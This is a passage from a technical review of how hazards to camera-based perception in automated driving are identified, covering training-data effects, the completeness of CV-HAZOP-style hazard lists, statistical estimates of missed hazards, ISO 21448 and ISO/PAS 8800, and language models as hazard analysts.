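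The other position is that training data now explains more of the failures, so an analysis should start there. Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers need to understand the underlying weakness, because the same wrong output can have different causes that require different remedies. Results from broader training also support this position. In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues combined several segmentation datasets and report that the resulting models generalise better to unseen datasets. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) trained one model on many datasets and reached the best semantic segmentation score on WildDash 2, but the model was only slightly more robust to the labelled hazards.

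To separate the two causes, a study has to vary the training data with the test images fixed, and the optical conditions with the network fixed. The HRNet results in the ACDC study by Sakaridis and colleagues come close to this. The table shows HRNet's mIoU in percent.

| Training data | Clear scenes (Cityscapes) | Fog, night, rain and snow (ACDC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 80.4 | 35.3 | 45.1 |
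| Cityscapes and ACDC | 81.2 | 74.8 | 6.4 |

Adding ACDC's training images closed 86 percent of the gap, so the test images must have contained most of the information the network needed. Bad weather in the training data accounts for only part of this improvement, because the added images also taught the network about ACDC's camera and Swiss roads.

Even after training only on ACDC, with similar numbers of images for each condition, HRNet scored about 12 points lower at night than in rain. Darkness removes detail and adds sensor noise, which could explain the gap, although the scenes were not identical.

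Zendel and colleagues tested the same type of network on the same hidden images before and after further training with WildDash 2. The table, calculated from their results, shows what share of the impact disappeared for each of the six hazards that originally had the largest impact.

| Hazard cluster | Reduction in impact |
|---|---|
| Underexposure | 61% |
| Overexposure | 57% |
| Coverage of the road | 55% |
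| Particles | 51% |
| Blur | 31% |
| Windscreen | 8% |

The small reductions for blur and windscreen fit the idea that training cannot restore lost detail. Overexposure fits it less well, since a pixel at its maximum value contains no detail either. This is possibly because only part of an overexposed image is completely white, and a network can learn to use the washed-out remainder and infer what lies in the white area from its surroundings. Some groups are also small, with about 12 severe images for particles, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

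Together, the results suggest that training data is the main reason for performance losses in common bad conditions such as fog and snow. The list of optical hazards is still useful, because somebody has to decide which conditions to include in the training data.

### Glare that a network has seen before

Many failures need both an optical change and a gap in training. For example, when low sun reflects off the side of a van, the brightest spot in the image loses all detail, but the wheels and outline are still visible. A network may recognise the van if it was trained on many such images, but may miss it if its training images were taken under cloudy skies.

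The catalogue's light-source entries already include hazards that depend on a network's training. ID 30 describes a lamp that has moved, which lowers the detection rate if the algorithm was trained on the old scene. ID 84 describes light with part of its spectrum missing, which makes the surroundings look different from those in training. Both are hazards even though the light may still carry enough information.

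Engineers can retrain a detector to estimate how much of its loss in performance is due to training and how much to lost image detail. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of vans in ordinary light and 60 percent in glare, and training with glare raises the second figure to 88 percent without changing the first. At least 28 of the 35 lost percentage points were then due to the original training. The other 7 may be due to lost detail, though better training might recover some of them.

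Training a network on one optical hazard may not protect it against others. Michaelis and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on several kinds of distortion still generalise poorly to new ones. Training with glare therefore gives little assurance about raindrops or dust, which is a strong reason to keep a detailed list of optical hazards. But even covering the whole list would not address the model's failure to recognise a scooter or a cow in a clear image.

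### Errors without bad weather in 2025 and 2026

Image corruption accounts for less than half of the points that recent driving models lose on corrupted images. In the November 2026 comparison by Fu and colleagues, six of the models that plan a path from camera images scored 9.1 to 14.2 points below the maximum of 100 on clean images. The five corruptions lowered their scores by only another 1.0 to 5.6 points on average, so 65 to 92 percent of each model's shortfall under corruption was already present on clean images.

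The score measures the quality of the planned path, so the shortfall may not come from learned failures of vision alone. A model may recognise everything correctly and still plan badly, and even a good plan may not earn 100 points. Still, a test limited to image quality would miss most of the shortfall. Abrecht and colleagues' list would also miss some of it, because they restrict the list to perception. They note that end-to-end driving, in which one model turns sensor data into a driving plan, raises additional problems.

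The vision-language models in DriveBench often gave plausible answers with no image at all, so a correct answer on a clear image does not prove that the model used the image. Testers could change one relevant detail, such as the colour of a traffic light, and check whether the answer changes.

The 2025 study by Backhaus and colleagues again suggests that the variety of the training data affects segmentation performance. Training on more Cityscapes images lowered the network's WildDash score and training on images from 12 datasets raised it, although the optical hazards in the test images were the same each time.

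Teams can also apply guidewords directly to the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends using HAZOP to specify a dataset's requirements and design, as part of the safety analysis that the standard ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. Its guidewords include "no", "less" and "wrong", and one deviation it gives is a lack of pedestrians at night. A team could take "pedestrians at night" as the parameter and ask what happens if the dataset has none, has too few or labels them wrongly. This would bring rare objects and poor labels into the analysis before training begins. The paper notes that the method is laborious, depends on expert judgement and gives only qualitative results. The guideword "less" can prompt a team to look for missing night scenes, but the team needs experiments to find out how many are enough.

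## How the completeness of hazard lists was judged

When a guideword study lists no hazard for some part of a system, that part may have none, or the analysts may have missed one. The list looks the same in both cases, so anyone using it as evidence of safety needs another way to judge what it leaves out.

When testers call their work complete, they may mean that the list contains every relevant hazard, that a dataset has an example of every hazard on the list, or that it has enough examples of each to test a system properly. One can be true without the others. For instance, if a list omits glare, a dataset without glare can still cover every hazard on the list.

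| Study | Is the list complete? | Does the data cover the list? | Are there enough images per hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-HAZOP, 2015 | Argued from the procedure | Measured for three datasets | No, one example was enough |
| Stereo audit, 2017 | Not tested | Measured for five dataset groups | No, but it recommends graded series |
| ImageNet-C, 2019 | Not tested | Yes, by design | Yes, 50,000 images per corruption and severity |
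| WildDash 2, 2022 | Not tested | Not measured by hazard ID | For some of its ten clusters |
| York perception HAZOP, 2022 | Partial, according to its authors | No dataset | No dataset |

### The case for CV-HAZOP's completeness

Zendel and colleagues describe their catalogue as an "exhaustive checklist" that would ensure complete test datasets, but later in the article they say they do not consider it final. They justify the list by the method they used to make it.

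The analysts considered all 884 combinations of guideword and parameter in their matrix. But an analyst had to find only one meaning for each combination, and some combinations have several. The procedure has no rule for deciding when an analyst has found them all.

At least three of the authors covered each location, which protects against one person's oversights but not against gaps in what all of them knew. Their experience came mostly from before neural networks became dominant in the field, which may be one reason the catalogue has so little on failures of learned systems.

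The team also calculated the share of guideword-parameter combinations that had at least one meaning. This share shows how well the guidewords suit the parameters, but it is a poor measure of completeness. An interpretation such as "the sensor emits light" counts as much as one such as "there is fog", and a team could raise the share by accepting more far-fetched interpretations.

Merging the analysts' separate results made the list longer and more consistent, but as a result the published entries do not show how many analysts found each hazard. Those counts could have been used to estimate how many hazards there were that no analyst found.

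Finally, the team invited additions to the list. Most of the increase from 947 entries to 1,470 probably comes from counting rows differently, so it is weak evidence that the first list had missed more than a third of the hazards. A dated record of additions would be better evidence of completeness. If many people had used the list for years and rarely found anything new, it would probably be close to complete for their applications.

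### Complete relative to a model

A full matrix is complete only for the model and parameters used to build it. One more parameter would have given the Vienna team 17 more combinations to consider, and the team could not have discovered from the original 884 that these were missing.

For example, the catalogue has no entry for test images that are nearly identical to training images, because its model does not include testing. Someone would have to change the model to fill this gap, since going through the matrix again would not fill it.

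In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee distinguish epistemic from ontological uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a known gap, such as not knowing how much fog a detector can tolerate. Ontological uncertainty means that the model lacks something relevant. Their example is a model of two planets that fails because of a third planet nobody knew about. More tests in fog reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not reveal a condition missing from the hazard list. Gansch and Adee conclude that ontological uncertainty never disappears entirely for a system that operates in an open environment.

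Safety engineers disagree about whether this makes completeness a pointless goal. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd to call completeness impossible, since any decent hazard analysis method has a test of relative completeness, though usually an informal one. For a HAZOP, the test is whether the team has considered every combination. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

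The 2017 stereo checklist does fairly well by Taylor's standard. Its authors state that they left out most hazards involving time, so a user knows that flickering lights and similar effects need a separate analysis, which would not be clear from the word "exhaustive".

It has also found its way into safety arguments. Salay and colleagues describe CV-HAZOP as a systematic method of "exhaustively identifying" what can interfere with computer vision. They suggest using it to divide driving into conditions, such as fog or low sun, and adding up the risk:

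misperception rate = Σ (rate in condition × share of driving in that condition)

One of the conditions is "nominal", which covers all driving in which none of the listed conditions holds. Any hazard missing from the list therefore ends up there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has these rates:

| Condition | Share of driving | Misperception rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
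| Low sun | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Nominal | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.83% |

Now suppose the list omits spray from lorries, which occurs in 1 percent of driving and has a misperception rate of 20 percent. If the nominal test images contain no spray, the true total is about 1.02 percent. The formula is still correct, but engineers have applied it to unrepresentative images. A random sample of nominal driving would include some spray and so partly protect the estimate against gaps in the list.

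Salay and colleagues make a separate claim about dangerous driving situations that their analysis does not cover. As possible evidence, they cite a US classification of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 percent could be a basis for limiting the leftover risk. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. The classification concerns traffic situations, so it provides no evidence that a list of visual hazards is complete.

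### Pairs of hazards

Even a complete list of single hazards would leave their combinations untested. The first stereo audit had 289 relevant hazards, which form

289 × 288 / 2 = 41,616

pairs and almost four million groups of three. The shorter stereo checklist of 117 hazards still has 6,786 pairs.

Many pairs of conditions are impossible or harmless. Others may be no worse than expected from the separate effects of each condition. If glare alone makes a detector miss 20 percent of pedestrians and rain alone makes it miss 10 percent, it would miss 28 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) in both together if the effects were independent. The pair needs its own entry if the detector misses far more than that, perhaps because a wet road reflects the low sun into the lens.

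An image with ten hazards covers 45 pairs of hazards, so in theory 925 such images would be enough to cover all 41,616 pairs. But if a detector failed on one of these images, engineers would have ten possible causes to investigate. In the 2017 audit, examples with only one hazard were preferred, which makes failures easier to explain but leaves most pairs uncovered.

Nobody went through all the pairs, so the catalogue includes only the combinations that the analysts thought of, such as two lights shining on one object.

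Analyses of whole vehicles have the same difficulty. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) note that the analysis of the driverless roadworks truck generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios, even though the truck's task is limited. They propose starting from what an observer outside the vehicle could see, such as braking without need or failing to turn. Analysts then have to assess a drift into oncoming traffic only once, whether it results from inaccurate lane detection, a bad steering signal or a damaged wheel.

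This makes it easier to cover all the ways a vehicle can behave dangerously, but it does not help a test engineer find which combination of rain, darkness and worn markings causes the lane detector to fail.

### How little one image proves

Hazard coverage counts a hazard as covered if a dataset has a single example. To see how weak a test this is, suppose that a detector passes all n images of a hazard. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, follows from

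(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| Images passed without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing a failure rate of at most 1 percent for each of the 117 stereo hazards would take 299 images per hazard, or almost 35,000 in total, even if the algorithm never failed. The images must also be independent, so 299 images from one foggy drive would not be enough. WildDash 2 probably has about 12 hidden road scenes with severe particles. A network that passed all of them could still fail on 22 percent of such scenes.

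Salay and colleagues calculate a limit for each condition from the measured error rate m and the number of images N:

limit = m + z × √(m(1 − m) / N)

For a 99 percent confidence interval, z is 2.58. With 6 errors in 300 images, m is 2 percent and the limit is about 4.1 percent. A detector that makes no errors needs the calculation behind the table instead, because m would be 0 and this formula would give a limit of 0 however few images the team used.

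### Accident records

The most direct way to check a hazard list is to see whether it included the causes of later accidents. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that in the process industry, where HAZOP has its longest record, studies made after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and notes that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness.

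*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises experiments by Suokas that gave a more favourable result. HAZOP teams found 89 percent of the known hazards of the kind that HAZOP is meant to find. When Suokas used the hazards in accident reports as the standard, the figure was 71 percent. The drop is a reason not to check a method only against hazards that other analysts have thought of. Accident reports are incomplete too, because some hazards may never cause an accident during a system's lifetime.

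Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for CV-HAZOP. A small trial with the crashes described earlier gives mixed results. The catalogue contains glare and fog, two of the conditions in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla, but the York tables have no row for the late recognition in the Tempe crash. A few well-known crashes are too small a sample to give a percentage.

Disengagement records, which log when a human driver takes over from an automated system, could supply many more cases. They would be useful here only if they included the sensor data, because a note that cites only a "perception error" does not identify a visual hazard.

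### Comparison with a second method

Analysts can also check a hazard list by applying a second method to the same system and seeing which hazards it adds. One candidate is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines a system's control loops for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants applied STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis to software. The STPA group was on average 12 percent more effective than the failure mode group and 21 percent more effective than the fault tree group, but needed 22 minutes longer than the failure mode group. The experiment did not include HAZOP, so it does not show whether STPA would find more visual hazards than guidewords.

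The hazards that STPA finds depend on its model of the system, just as with HAZOP. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also models how developers train a network and what happens inside it. STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because the larger model contains more actions that can go wrong. DeepSTPA also takes more time. Two methods therefore check each other best when their models differ, for instance when one follows light and the other follows commands.

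### Searching field data for missing conditions

Recordings from the road can reveal conditions that no analyst has listed, but nobody can look through all of them. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to reduce the work:

1. Experts put the triggering conditions they know into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of conditions and errors depend on each other.
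2. Software learns the probabilities from recorded scenes.
3. A statistical test picks out scenes that fit the model poorly.
4. Experts examine these scenes for a condition that the model lacks, add it and repeat the test.

The test selected around 3 percent of the scenes. Adding traffic density to the model reduced the number of selected scenes with missed objects by roughly 25 percent, and adding occlusion reduced it by roughly 50 percent. These reductions are evidence that the new conditions explained some of the errors.

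The conditions that the paper calls novel were new only to that model. CV-HAZOP has had several entries on occlusion since 2015, so a team that started from the catalogue would probably have included occlusion. Field data is most useful for finding hazards that remain after a team has used the existing lists. It is also limited to what the fleet has encountered and recorded. If all the recordings come from summer, they will miss a hazard that occurs only in snow.

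### Estimating what two analysts missed

Analysts can estimate the number of missing hazards without waiting for accidents. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works when two people search separately for the same things.

Suppose analyst A finds 60 hazards, analyst B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. B found 30 of A's 60, or half. If B is equally good at finding the others, B's 50 hazards are half of all that exist, so the total is about 100. In general,

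N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

where N_AB is the number that both found. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different hazards, which leaves about 20 unseen.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that widely used versions of this estimate are often too low, especially if the two lists have little in common. Their exact formula for the average number of unseen items is

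unseen = (N_A − N_AB + 1)(N_B − N_AB + 1) / (N_AB − 2)

For the two analysts, the formula gives 31 × 21 / 28, or about 23. The standard deviation is about 9, so the true number could easily be 10 or 40. The formula strictly applies only to people who stop after a set number of finds, but Webster and Kemp report a similar result for open-ended searches when the numbers are large.

The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. They rarely are, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 140 hazards. Forty are obvious, and each analyst has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other 100 are obscure, with a 20 percent chance each. On average, each analyst then finds 56 hazards, with about 36 in common. The formula gives a total of about 86. The analysts would believe they had missed about 10 hazards when they had missed about 64.

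Shared training has the same effect. If neither analyst knows about rolling shutter, its hazards appear on neither list and do not change the estimate. Specialists in different fields can cause the opposite error. An optics expert and a machine learning expert may list so few of the same hazards that the formula greatly overestimates the total.

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to a real project. Two companies were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Each kept its own hazard list, compiled using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Safety auditors compared the lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

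| Comparison | Company 1 | Company 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The companies later dropped the optional features, so the last two rows are the fairer comparison. By the end, each company appeared to have found more than 85 percent of the hazards, but the estimated total also fell from 67.5 to 47 during the work. Analysis alone does not remove hazards from a design. Design changes may explain part of the fall, as may the way the companies and auditors grouped hazards.

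The lists are hard to compare when companies group hazards differently. One company listed stress, poor training and poor manuals, while the other listed only "human error". An auditor can count this as one match, three matches or none. The auditors also found some surprising gaps. One company had omitted poor ventilation, and the other had omitted excessive vibration.

A vision team could make the same comparison with little extra work. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) examines the use of capture-recapture in software inspection, where the estimated number of remaining defects helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again. The Vienna analysts worked separately at first, so they must have had separate lists, and they would only have had to count the overlap before merging them.

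### How often an unlisted condition will occur

Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, but one missing hazard that occurs every day may matter more than 50 that occur once in a decade. Good–Turing estimation deals with frequency. It uses the number of conditions that have occurred exactly once in a sample, f₁, and the sample size n:

probability that the next case has a new condition ≈ f₁ / n

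Suppose engineers trace 1,000 detector failures to their triggering conditions, and 12 of those conditions occurred only once. If future driving resembles the driving in the sample, about 1.2 percent of future failures will be triggered by a condition that is not yet on the list.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends this idea to conditions that are rare in the data as well as those that are absent. It estimates what share of a system's use involves conditions with fewer than a given number of examples. With a threshold of five examples, the share was about 95 percent both for wearable motion sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

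These figures depend heavily on how finely people divide the conditions. When Pal and colleagues subdivided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 states, and the share with too few examples rose. In a sample of 275 admissions with many possible diagnoses, few diagnoses can occur five times. The published results also use observed frequencies, which give an unseen condition a probability of zero, so they do not fully use the Good–Turing method. Pal and colleagues did not test perception hazards, and there seems to be no published Good–Turing estimate for the triggering conditions of a vision system.

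*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies a related method to traffic scenarios. It uses the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to get every card in a set. The paper calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs so that, with a chosen confidence, it contains every category above a certain frequency. To include a single category that makes up 0.1 percent of scenarios with 95 percent confidence, a dataset needs about 3,000 independent scenarios. For a category that makes up one in a million, it needs about 3 million.

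Conditions that are each very rare can together pose a large risk. If 10,000 conditions each occur in one scene in a million, together they affect 1 percent of scenes. After recording 100,000 scenes, engineers would have seen only about 950 of the conditions, and the other 9,050 would still affect 0.9 percent of scenes. Adding each new condition to the list would hardly reduce the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a distribution like this, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

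### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448 does not require a complete list of hazards. In a separate clause on unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO asks developers to produce validation results and evaluate the residual risk. Another clause covers observation after release and a process for resolving any problems found. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls it "practically impossible" to identify every insufficiency and every triggering condition, and discusses reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

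The standard provides a list of scenario factors as a starting point for finding conditions. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, the standard recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when developers do not understand well enough how the system and its surroundings interact.

An annex gives a numerical rule for accepting the remaining risk, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Developers set a maximum rate of harm and have to show, with a stated confidence, that the expected rate is lower. They can split the rate of hazardous behaviour into two parts:

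rate = probability of hazardous behaviour per trigger × frequency of the trigger

Suppose a car meets severe sun glare at most twice in 1,000 kilometres and fails dangerously in at most one of 10,000 such cases. It then fails dangerously in glare at most 0.2 times per million kilometres. If confidence in each limit is 97.5 percent, confidence in the result is at least 95 percent, because the two 2.5 percent chances of error add up to 5 percent.

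This calculation works for glare because glare is on the list. ISO's example uses a broader trigger, the presence of an object that the car could hit. The measured probability of missing the object then includes every cause, whether or not anyone has named it, as long as the test drives are a fair sample of real use. Developers can measure this without a complete list of hazards, but they need a great deal of test driving. If a car drives 3 million kilometres without a dangerous failure, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once per million kilometres.

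Sahu and Carlan note that the standard requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They recommend a runtime monitor, software that detects unfamiliar images while the system is in use and blocks the system's output. Failures that get past the monitor are then a measure of the remaining risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety analysis that can include the datasets. This can reveal some missing conditions earlier, but only those that a team thinks to look for.

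### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can draft a hazard list in minutes, which makes it easy to get a second or third list for comparison. Recent studies measure the quality of such analyses, but not how many perception hazards the models miss.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern one malfunction, an engine or motor that delivers unwanted drive force. Each model received the malfunction and a driving situation and had to describe what could happen and who was at risk. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was 0.20. The models often left out details that made the situation dangerous.

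The models were also poor at rating risk. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share of safety-relevant cases that the models wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. An analyst who used these ratings to shorten a hazard list would delete many entries that belong on it.

Using several models may add less than it seems to. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gave the same systems, including automatic emergency braking, to models from four companies. The models agreed on the substance of the losses to prevent but differed in how many they listed. Losses are broad outcomes, such as an injury, so they are easier to agree on than causes. The models have probably also learned from much of the same text. A capture-recapture estimate based on two of them could then be far too low, for the same reason as with two analysts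 who trained together.

In a direct test, people or models would list the visual hazards of a camera system, and the score would be how many they named from a list they had not seen. Nobody appears to have published such a test for perception. The 117 entries of the stereo checklist would be a convenient answer key for human teams but a poor one for language models, which may have trained on the checklist because it has been public since 2017. Hazards from a company's unpublished incident records would make a fairer test.
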